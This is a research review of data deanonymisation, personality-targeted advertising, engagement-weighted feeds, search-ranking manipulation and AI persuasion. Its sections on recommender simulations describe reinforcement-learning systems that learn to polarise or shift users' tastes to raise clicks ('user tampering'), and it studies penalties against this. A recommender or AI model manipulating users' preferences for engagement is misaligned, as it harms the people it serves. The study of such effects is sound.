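The program could single out 99% of the records from eight ratings and their dates, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. For the rest, those two ratings narrowed the 480,189 subscribers to the equivalent of about eight. Without any dates, six correct ratings out of eight identified 84% of subscribers, provided that the films were outside the 500 most popular.

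So little information is enough because hardly any two people have similar viewing histories. For most subscribers, Narayanan and Shmatikov found no one else in the data with a closely similar record. Netflix altered the data too little to prevent identification. When the researchers located two of their acquaintances in the data, at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one and at most 5 of 229 for the other.

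The researchers also tried the method on a few dozen people who had posted ratings publicly on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), and found two very strong matches. One person's private ratings included strong opinions about *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary about Noam Chomsky, which suggested his politics. They also included strong opinions about two films on the life of Jesus. The researchers had no independent way to confirm either match, and the sample was too small to show how many IMDb users the method could identify.

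Deleting the unusual items from a person's record would make them somewhat harder to identify, because identification depends on those items. It would do little to hide their traits, which Kosinski's models inferred mainly from popular Likes.

### Advertisements matched to personality

Knowing that someone is an introvert helps an advertiser only if introverts respond to different advertisements. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this with real campaigns on Facebook. Facebook let advertisers target people by what they had liked but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find Likes typical of introverts, such as "Stargate", and of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh".

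In one campaign, the researchers wrote introverted and extraverted advertisements for a beauty retailer and showed both styles to introverted and extraverted women. They did the same for a crossword app, using the personality trait of openness instead. In a third campaign, for a puzzle game whose usual audience was introverted, they compared the company's standard advertisement ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler one about winding down after a hard day.

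| Campaign | People reached | Extra clicks on matched ads | Extra purchases or installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | None | 54% |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 38% | 31% |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 30% | 15% |

These increases are on very low rates. The matched beauty advertisements led to about 151 purchases for every million women they reached, and the mismatched ones led to about 98. The extra 53 sales per million may be worthwhile for a shop, but almost everybody ignored both versions. Matz and colleagues consider their results conservative because they chose each audience by a single Like, and a full history would give a better idea of someone's personality. However, a mismatched advertisement is a weak baseline. Only the puzzle game campaign used a company's ordinary advertisement as the comparison, and the gentler version for introverts also differed from it in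 ways unrelated to personality.

In a 2018 reply, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic problem: Facebook had not shown the advertisements to random members of each audience. An advertising platform learns who responds to an advertisement and shows it to more people like them. Two advertisements can therefore reach different kinds of people, which Braun and Schwartz (2021) call "divergent delivery", and any difference in response may then reflect the people as well as the advertisements.

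Suppose an audience contains keen shoppers, who make 20 purchases per 10,000 people whichever advertisement they see, and other people, who make 5. If the platform shows one advertisement to a group that is 80% keen shoppers and another to a group that is 20% keen shoppers, the first will get 17 sales per 10,000 viewers and the second will get 8. The first will appear about twice as persuasive, although neither advertisement changed anyone's behaviour.

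Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's algorithms were highly unlikely to explain their results. The effects on purchases and installs also remained after adjusting for age and, for the crossword app, gender. But a platform can use information that the researchers never see to choose who gets an advertisement, so these adjustments cannot rule out the algorithms' influence. The campaigns are reasonable evidence that an advertiser can sell more by matching advertisements to audiences on Facebook, but weaker evidence that the match with personality persuaded people. Outsiders will find it hard to get stronger evidence, because platforms have little incentive to let them separate the effect of an advertisement's content from the effect of the choice of audience, as Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain.

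### Newer estimates of the effect of targeting

Researchers can avoid divergent delivery by deciding for themselves who sees each message. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, combined 53 experiments and found that personalised advertisements generally changed attitudes and intentions more than generic ones, because they seemed relevant to people. But the experiments covered many kinds of personalisation, and an advertisement can be relevant to someone's hobbies without relying on any assumptions about their personality.

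*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) also found that people judge political advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements match their personality. This held in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, and a pop-up warning made no meaningful difference. However, people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes, partly because changing a chatbot's style in earlier experiments on charitable giving affected people's trust in it but did not consistently affect their donations.

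Language models have made it easy to write a separate message for every reader, but the evidence that tailoring messages makes them more persuasive is mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, in studies with a total of 1,788 participants. In the 2025 experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI-written messages shifted political attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, but customised messages had no detectable advantage over a single generic one. *Sensed but Not Told* cites other large studies with similar results, as well as one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent.

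Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute how much they do. The newer experiments suggest that a good political argument often moves most people by a similar amount, so accurate inferences about a person do not reliably make them much easier to persuade.

### Cambridge Analytica and the 2016 elections

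*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts how Alexander Nix, chief executive of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, promoted its supposed success in 2016 at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. Another company, Global Science Research, had obtained Facebook data through a quiz app. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says*, the app collected data about its users and their friends, so one person's decision to take a quiz could expose many people who had never heard of it. The scandal that followed in 2018 concerned data on 87 million people, mostly Americans, and Cambridge Analytica soon closed.

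The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined what Cambridge Analytica had been able to do. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the ICO (2020) said the firm's models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's staff also privately doubted the predictions. The ICO described the methods as "in the main, well recognised processes using commonly available technology" (quoted in International Institute of Communications, *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data*, 2020).

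The ICO also found that the firm had not worked on the 2016 Brexit referendum beyond some initial inquiries, and that the Facebook data could not have helped with it because the data was about American voters. This contradicts *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which lists the Vote Leave campaign among the firm's work. Some newspapers took the ICO's letter as clearing everyone involved. Byline Times (2020) objected that the letter was a limited reply to a committee's questions, and that well-informed critics had never made the Brexit allegation.

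An earlier parliamentary inquiry had condemned targeting that plays on people's fears and prejudices, calling it more invasive than obviously false information. But neither the inquiry nor the ICO measured how many votes Cambridge Analytica had changed, so the company's claims of success remain unproven.

Other groups targeted voters in 2016 without modeling their personalities. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation, bought Facebook advertisements urging African Americans to boycott the election. It selected its audience by interest, using Facebook's own list, which included "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "African American history".

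*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of advertisements that discouraged voting, including some from this operation. About 13,500 Americans had installed a tool that recorded the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the election. The researchers checked official records to see who had voted. They weighted the people who had not seen such advertisements to match those who had on 35 characteristics, such as income and voting history. Turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen the advertisements and 67.75% among those who had not, a difference of 1.86 percentage points.

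Kim and colleagues say that this amounts to about 4.7 million votes nationally. That is roughly 1.86% of all Americans of voting age, so they seem to have assumed that all of them saw the advertisements. The estimated effects were much larger, at up to 17 points, among non-white voters in the places the advertisers targeted most, but the estimates for some of these smaller groups were imprecise.

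The study was also not an experiment. Advertisers chose whom to discourage, and they may have chosen people who were already less likely to vote in ways that the 35 characteristics did not capture. The researchers found some support for this doubt when they compared people who had seen the discouraging advertisements with people who had seen no political advertising, and found no significant difference in turnout.

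## How did systems built to predict choices come to influence them?

Recommender systems were first built to predict how much people would like things. The largest platforms later trained theirs to predict what people would do, such as click, keep watching or comment, and some began to optimize for activity over many visits. A system optimized for later clicks can get more of them by changing what its users want. Researchers have shown this several times in simulations, but there is much less evidence that recommenders on real platforms do it.

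### From ratings to watch time

In the early 1990s, people posted far more articles to netnews, the internet's public discussion groups, than anyone could read. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) presented a system to help people find articles they would like. Readers scored articles after reading them, and servers used these ratings to predict how other readers would score the same articles. Resnick and colleagues assumed that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again.

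A standard version of this method predicts the rating that person *u* will give item *i* as follows:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_v s_{uv}\,(r_{vi} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v |s_{uv}|}$$

Here *r̄_u* is the person's average rating, *r_vi* is the rating another reader *v* gave the item, and *s_uv* measures how closely the two readers' past ratings agree, from −1 to 1. Suppose Ann's average rating is 3 out of 5. Ben, whose agreement with her is 0.8, scored an article 2 points above his own average. Carl, who tends to disagree with her (−0.4), scored it 1 point below his. Ann's predicted rating is 3 + (1.6 + 0.4)/1.2, or about 4.7.

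The Netflix Prize popularised a different method, matrix factorisation, which gives every film and every customer a short list of numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. One entry might turn out to track how violent a film is in the film's list and how much the customer likes violence in the customer's list, though nobody has to label it. The team that won the $1 million prize in 2009 predicted ratings 10.06% more accurately than Netflix's own system.

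Netflix tested contestants on ratings that its customers had already given, so contestants could not improve their scores by changing anyone's taste in films. In a live system, predictions can affect the ratings that follow. GroupLens, for example, showed people a predicted score for an article before they rated it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Adomavicius and co-workers in which recommendations shifted people's ratings towards the system's predictions. A recommender could therefore look more accurate than it was, even when its builders aimed only for accuracy.

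Ratings are also scarce, because most people don't bother to give them, while everyone who uses a service leaves clicks. But a click on a video shows only that its title and picture were appealing. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching over those that just attracted clicks. Suppose 10% of the people shown one video click on it and watch for 30 seconds, while 4% of those shown another click on it and watch for five minutes. Each time YouTube shows the first video, it gets an average of 3 seconds of viewing, compared with 12 for the second, so the second now ranks higher. This change made misleading titles less profitable, but it also meant that YouTube judged the system by how much of people's time it took up.

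### Facebook's weighted score

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would give more prominence to posts that start conversations. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher in the feed. Many feed algorithms combine such predictions into a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

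Here *p_k* is the predicted probability that the viewer will take action *k*, such as liking the post or commenting on it, and the weight *w_k* is the value the company chooses to give that action.

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes the scoring as one step in a longer process at Facebook. The system gathers more than a thousand posts a person could see, and a quick model cuts them to about 500. More powerful models then predict the person's reactions to each post and combine the predictions into a score. A last step adds variety, so the person doesn't get one video after another.

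Facebook kept its weights private until internal documents reached *The Wall Street Journal*. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported the points that the company assigned to each interaction in 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

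Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The Journal also listed replies to event invitations at 30 points, but a CNN story carried by the television station KVIA put them at 15. CNN also said a comment counted as significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words.

Suppose the feed uses these points as its weights. A friend's dog photo has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. A post about immigration has only a 5% chance of a like but a 4% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25. The post ranks above the photo even if its comments are angry, because the formula gives angry and kind comments the same value.

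Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, defended the change by saying that interacting with friends was better for people's well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. But internal memos show that the company was also worried about a fall in comments, likes and reshares during 2017. According to KVIA, it chose the points partly by experiment, giving some posts extra likes or comments and using the results to predict how much more people would post. Facebook therefore planned to influence people to post more.

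The change also influenced what some organisations posted, which was not an announced aim. Hagey and Horwitz report that a Polish party's social media team told Facebook the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own tone, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India. Facebook later lowered some of the weights. By September 2020, a reaction emoji counted for between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

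Twitter, now X, used the same kind of sum. In the version it published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. Li and Gao point out that in any such sum, one kind of reaction can make up for another, so a post predicted to get few replies can still rank highly if it is predicted to get enough likes. In their simulation, adjusting the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts linking to unreliable websites, but holding back posts unless they also had enough predicted replies and quotes reduced it considerably.

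Outsiders can check only part of this on the real system. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the company's published code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X has not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

### Why looking further ahead changes the best plan

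All the scores above concern a person's reaction to the next post. Suppose instead that a recommender shows someone ten items, one at a time, to get as many clicks as possible. Neutral items get an average of 0.5 clicks each. Polarising items get only 0.4 at first, but after three of them the person has firmer opinions, and matching items then get 0.7.

$$\text{neutral plan: } 10 \times 0.5 = 5.0 \qquad \text{polarising plan: } 3 \times 0.4 + 7 \times 0.7 = 6.1$$

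A system that considers only the next round compares 0.5 clicks with 0.4 and picks the neutral item. It makes the same choice every round, so the person's tastes never change and the system never finds the polarising plan. A system that compares totals over ten rounds chooses that plan. Five rounds would be enough, because the polarising plan would then total 2.6 clicks, against 2.5 for showing the neutral item each time.

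Designers can also make later clicks count for less. The polarising plan loses if each round counts for half as much as the one before it, but wins if each counts for 80% as much.

The arithmetic, and therefore the recommender's reward, would be the same if the three early items had introduced the person to birdwatching and she turned out to love it. Her clicks would rise because she had learned that birdwatching existed, and she might be grateful. A company that sees only the clicks cannot easily distinguish this from an induced preference shift.

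Recommenders have traditionally looked one step ahead, but companies have increasingly tried to raise engagement over the long term. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, cite work at YouTube and Meta that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A system that uses this method could find plans that raise engagement by shifting users' tastes. The use of the method doesn't show that any company's system has found such a plan, or that real people's tastes would shift in the way the plan requires.

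### How short-sighted systems can shift users

Training a recommender to pursue only immediate rewards may not prevent the problem, because the process that trains or selects it can still reward later effects. Krueger and colleagues also built a small game to study this. In each round, a program chooses to "defect" or "cooperate". Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in that round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. They trained the programs to maximize only the current round's score, so a program that worked as intended would always defect.

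Programs with ordinary training did not learn to cooperate. But many did when the researchers added the outer loop from the number-guessing test, which copies the best performers. The loop ranked programs by their latest reward, and a program that had cooperated in the previous round started with a one-point advantage. Copying the top performers therefore spread cooperation, even though no individual program was optimizing for future reward.

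Q-learning, a common learning method, sometimes produced the same result without any outer loop. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last choice, it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and defected just after defecting, when the reward was −0.5. This made cooperating look better for the current round than it was.

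Companies run a similar selection process when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one that retains the most users. Suppose two versions both look one round ahead, but one overestimates how many clicks polarising items will get and so shows three of them early on. After ten rounds, its users have clicked 6.1 times on average, against 5.0 for the other. An engineer who compares these averages will keep the version with the mistake, and may never learn that the mistake led to the extra clicks.

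In the news simulation, the loop caused extra drift only when the recommender predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, it caused less drift than ordinary training. A test on a weak early version could therefore miss the problem. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that a program would not benefit from changes it had caused. This largely worked in simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

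### A recommender that polarised simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested a recommender that looked ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five types of user, "strong left", began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%.

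The recommender used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, *Q(s, a)*, of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each recommendation it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward (1 for a click), *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is a possible next action, and *η* controls how fast the estimate changes. *γ* sets how much later rewards count. If it is zero, only the next click counts. The situation consisted of how many articles from each source the recommender had shown and how many the user had clicked on. The program had no direct information about anyone's opinions.

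The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it inferred which political side a user was on. In the second quarter, it mainly showed articles from the opposing side, although few users clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it mainly showed articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click on. It used this strategy on left-wing and right-wing users, including types not in its training data, but not on centrists, whose tastes it could not usefully change.

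Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect preferences. They also considered rewarding the recommender according to a fixed model of each person's tastes, which would remove the reward for changing those tastes. But someone who became interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting recommendations that suited their old interests.

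The polarising strategy performed only slightly better than a crude alternative that recommended sources at random for the first ten rounds and then kept recommending whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to polarisation even though a harmless strategy was almost as good. But the small difference also suggests that a company might lose little by preventing polarisation.

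### Estimating and penalising the shifts

Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. They represented each person's tastes and each item as lists of numbers, and multiplied the two to get the item's value to that person. They trained a neural network on simulated users' past choices to predict what each user would choose next and to infer the tastes behind that choice. They could estimate how those tastes would develop under a recommender nobody had used yet by feeding the network's predictions back into it.

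To decide which changes to discourage, they compared people's tastes with two reference points: their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of three quantities:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\right]$$

Here *x_t* is the item the person chooses at time *t*, *u_t* is their taste at that time, *u₀* is their taste at the start, and *u_t^random* is the taste they would have had under random recommendations. The last two terms reward choices that would also have suited the person if the recommender had not changed their taste.

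The table gives total engagement judged by each set of tastes, where higher is better:

| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender produced the most engagement, but it did so by changing people's tastes so much that they would originally have seen no value in what they ended up choosing. The short-sighted one changed tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty prevented most of this change. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but few companies would agree, since engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

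Those figures come from a test in which the researchers knew exactly how their simulated users' tastes changed. They also trained recommenders on the neural network's estimates, which is closer to what a company could do. The penalised version still scored much higher on the sum of the three measures, 15.52 against 3.36.

The choice of reference points is debatable. Random recommendations also influence people, and a system that kept everyone's tastes as they were would be a poor guide to music. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes and present the reference points as a cautious first attempt.

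### What simulations leave open

In each of these simulations, the researchers assumed from the start that recommendations would change people. Krueger and colleagues made users more interested in whatever topic the recommender put first. Kasirzadeh and Evans made partisans react against the other side, a simplified version of an effect some studies have found on social media. Carroll and colleagues made people with certain tastes more predictable, and they say they chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences.

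The simulations are therefore good evidence that a learning system can find and exploit such an effect if it exists. They can't show how large the effect is in real people, or whether a commercial system could detect it among everything else that changes what people click on. Kasirzadeh and Evans's program chose from three sources and learned about five types of user. A real platform has millions of items, and what its users click on also changes when they talk to their families, change jobs or get bored.

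### Audits of YouTube

YouTube has been the main test case. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that its recommender promoted increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes the conflicting results of later studies. Ledwich and Zaitsev found in 2019 that the recommender tended to favour mainstream media over radical or fringe channels, while Ribeiro and co-workers found in 2020 that recommendations could lead users to extremist content.

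These findings can both be true. According to *AutoLike* (2025), Ribeiro's team started with a few channels they knew to be radical and collected related ones through keyword searches and YouTube's recommendations. This method can show that a route to extreme videos exists, but not how many people take it. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so audits from different years may have tested different systems.

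Records of what real people watched are better evidence of how many reach extreme videos through recommendations. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* cites a 2021 analysis of browsing data in which most viewers of extreme videos reached them directly or through links on other websites, and other work that emphasises subscriptions. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest, based on such findings, that people may have been looking for these videos. The findings are fairly strong evidence against the idea that recommendations routinely lead ordinary viewers to extremism. They don't rule out a smaller or slower influence, because someone who subscribes to a channel may have discovered it through a recommendation months earlier.

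Recent audits have covered more countries and situations, often using sock puppets, automated browsers that imitate users and record what YouTube recommends. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used them to study French news during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each sock puppet began with no viewing history, opened a news video and let autoplay choose the next four. Together they watched about 59,000 videos and recorded 1.31 million recommendations. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) ran sock puppets on computers in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) tested whether YouTube's recommendations changed after sock puppets opened political or misleading news articles on other websites.

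Sock puppets can reveal what YouTube shows to a given kind of visitor, but they can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes, because they have none. They are also poorly suited to detecting slow effects. The French sessions ended after five videos, and the researchers in Kyrgyzstan used each sock puppet only once so earlier viewing would not affect later results. Audits can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier TikTok results were hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time.

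To show that a live recommender shifts preferences, researchers would have to follow real people for months and change the recommendations for a randomly chosen subset of them. The YouTube audits did not do this. They tested whether the recommender leads people towards extreme videos, which is only one way it might change what they want.

### Influence without a change in preferences

A feed can also promote extreme posts without calculating future effects or changing anyone's tastes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports experiments in which people read news in rankings that either ignored active engagement or rewarded it. People with more extreme views engaged more, so rewarding engagement moved the articles they liked up the list. More moderate people then saw those articles and interacted with them too,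 which made the articles appear even more popular. The participants knew they were in a study, so they may have behaved differently from people on a real platform.

Audits of Twitter and X have found a gap between what people react to and what they say they want. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's feed algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the first ten from a chronological feed. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24) than the chronological ones. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets to those in the chronological feed.

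Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared the posts in 715 X users' feeds with their answers to a questionnaire about personal values. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm treating replies as a sign that users want more similar posts, even though people often reply because they disagree.

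## How much do rankings and feeds change opinions and behaviour?

In experiments, search rankings and feeds have changed people's stated opinions by between zero and more than 20 percentage points. The largest shifts occurred when people used a biased search engine to choose between foreign politicians they knew almost nothing about, and the shifts were much smaller when people knew the candidates. A Facebook message encouraging people to vote had an even smaller effect, changing turnout by less than half a percentage point. Switching on X's feed algorithm changed some political opinions, but switching it off did not change them back.

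### Biased search rankings

People mostly click on results near the top of the page. In one analysis of about 300 million search engine clicks, 32.5% went to the first result and 17.6% to the second. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether someone who controlled the order of results could use this habit to change votes. Their 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate, reports five experiments with a total of 4,556 people.

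The first three experiments each used 102 people from the San Diego area. They had to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. They read short biographies, said how they would vote, spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine, and then said again how they would vote. Everybody could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. Another group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

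The fourth experiment repeated this online with 2,100 Americans. For the fifth, the researchers recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election and gave each a ranking that favoured one of the three main candidates.

Epstein and Robertson measured the effect with a figure they called vote manipulation power (VMP):

$$\mathrm{VMP} = \frac{x' - x}{x}$$

Here *x* is the number of people across all the biased groups who, before searching, supported the candidate their ranking favoured, and *x′* is the number who did so afterwards. In the first experiment, 8 of the 34 people in the pro-Gillard group supported her before searching and 22 did afterwards. In the pro-Abbott group, the number supporting him rose from 23 to 24. So *x* is 31, *x′* is 46, and the VMP is 15/31, or 48.4%.

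The favoured candidates gained 15 votes among the 68 people in the two biased groups, or about 22 votes per 100 people, so the 48.4% figure is not the share of people whose votes the rankings changed. The table gives both figures for each experiment.

| Experiment | People | VMP | Votes gained per 100 people in the biased groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego | 102 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| 2. San Diego, bias slightly disguised | 102 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
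| 3. San Diego, bias better disguised | 102 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| 4. United States, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| 5. India, during an election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

To disguise the bias, the researchers moved one result favouring the other candidate up to fourth or third place. A quarter of the people in the biased groups showed some awareness of the bias in the first experiment, and nobody did in the third.

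In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticised the VMP because it adds together the gains of rival candidates, although anyone rigging an election would favour just one of them. With three candidates, the VMP can exceed 100%. Suppose there are three groups of 600 people, and each candidate starts with 200 supporters in every group. Each group sees a ranking biased towards a different candidate, which raises that candidate's support in the group to 420. Together the candidates gain 660 votes, and dividing this by the 600 initial supporters gives a VMP of 110%. Zweig calculates that in India each ranking moved only 2–4% of the people who saw it.

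The VMP exaggerates how many people changed their minds, as Zweig says, but in a two-candidate race it is a reasonable guide to the winning margin. If 100 undecided voters are evenly split and a ranking moves an average of 18.6 of them to one candidate, that candidate wins by 68.6 to 31.4. The margin is 37.2 points, almost the same as the VMP in the fourth experiment. This does not work with three candidates, because the margin then depends on which rival loses the votes.

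Zweig also objects that the calculation ignores the control group, which could have served as a baseline. Including it makes the fourth experiment more convincing. Gillard gained 6.3 points with the neutral ranking and 24.6 with the ranking in her favour, and lost 12.6 with the ranking against her. Compared with the neutral ranking, the biased rankings therefore raised her support by about 18 points or lowered it by about 19, although everyone had access to the same pages.

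The paper's best-known figures are its least reliable. Epstein and Robertson claimed that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by "20% or more". Zweig traces this number to the Indian experiment, where the VMP rose from 10.6% to 19.8% after the researchers left out 56 people who had turned against the favoured candidate. Leaving them out was bound to raise the figure. Epstein and Robertson argued that a search company could avoid showing biased results to such people, but they did not test whether it could identify them in advance.

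They also reported a VMP of 80% for moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. This was the highest figure among the many overlapping groups they looked at, and the highest of many noisy figures is usually too high.

The experiments are strong evidence that the order of search results influences people who know little about the candidates. On a 10-point scale, the Americans in the online experiment rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.9 on average, while the Indian voters rated theirs at about 8. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 18.6 and 3.6 points. But even the Indian voters only stated their intentions, right after using a mock search engine with a very one-sided ranking. The experiments tested what a search company could do, and are not evidence that any company has done it.

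### Warning people about the bias

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the online experiment with 3,600 people, mostly Americans, who chose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for prime minister in Britain's 2015 election. The VMP was 39.0% among the third who got no warning, close to the earlier result. It was 22.1% among the third who saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and 13.8% among the rest, who saw both the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate that result favoured. Halving these figures gives shifts of roughly 20, 11 and 7 percentage points. Only a ranking that alternated between pro-Cameron and pro-Miliband pages prevented the effect.

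People who noticed the bias by themselves were no better protected. About 8% of those without a warning mentioned it in their comments, and their VMP was 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for everyone else. Epstein and Robertson had seen a similar pattern in 2015. They suggested that people trust search rankings so much that they take a bias towards a candidate as a sign that the candidate is better. The people who noticed may also have differed from the others in other ways, since the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed.

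These warnings would be hard to use on a real search engine. Four people had rated the pages for bias beforehand, so the banner was always correct. Epstein and colleagues proposed a browser extension that would detect bias automatically, but someone would first have to define bias for each subject.

The effect extends beyond elections. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024) reports opinion shifts of 17.8% to 30.9% on three other topics.

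### Facebook's voting message

Facebook tested its influence on real votes during the US congressional elections of 2 November 2010. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) describe the experiment in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. The company put a message at the top of about 60 million adults' feeds that encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, and had a button marked "I Voted". The message also showed pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,044 people saw the message without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no message.

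The researchers matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' pictures than among those who saw no message. The version without pictures made no measurable difference.

At first sight, 0.39% of 60 million people would be about 234,000 extra votes. But the researchers counted only users whose names and birthdates they could match to a voting record, and then scaled up because their records covered about 40% of the country's registered voters:

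$$\frac{6.3 \text{ million} \times 0.0039}{0.40} \approx 61{,}000 \text{ votes}$$

The message added an estimated 280,000 more votes through the close friends of people who saw it. The researchers identified close friends by how often pairs of users interacted on Facebook. Each close friend who received the message raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points, and the average user had about ten close friends. The total of 340,000 extra votes was about 0.14% of the voting-age population.

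The estimate is imprecise, even with millions of people. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on turnout runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points, or between 9,000 and 114,000 direct votes. The effect through friends, which accounts for four fifths of the total, was only a little larger than Bond and colleagues would have expected from chance. The total could also be too low, because it leaves out any effect on people whose records they could not match.

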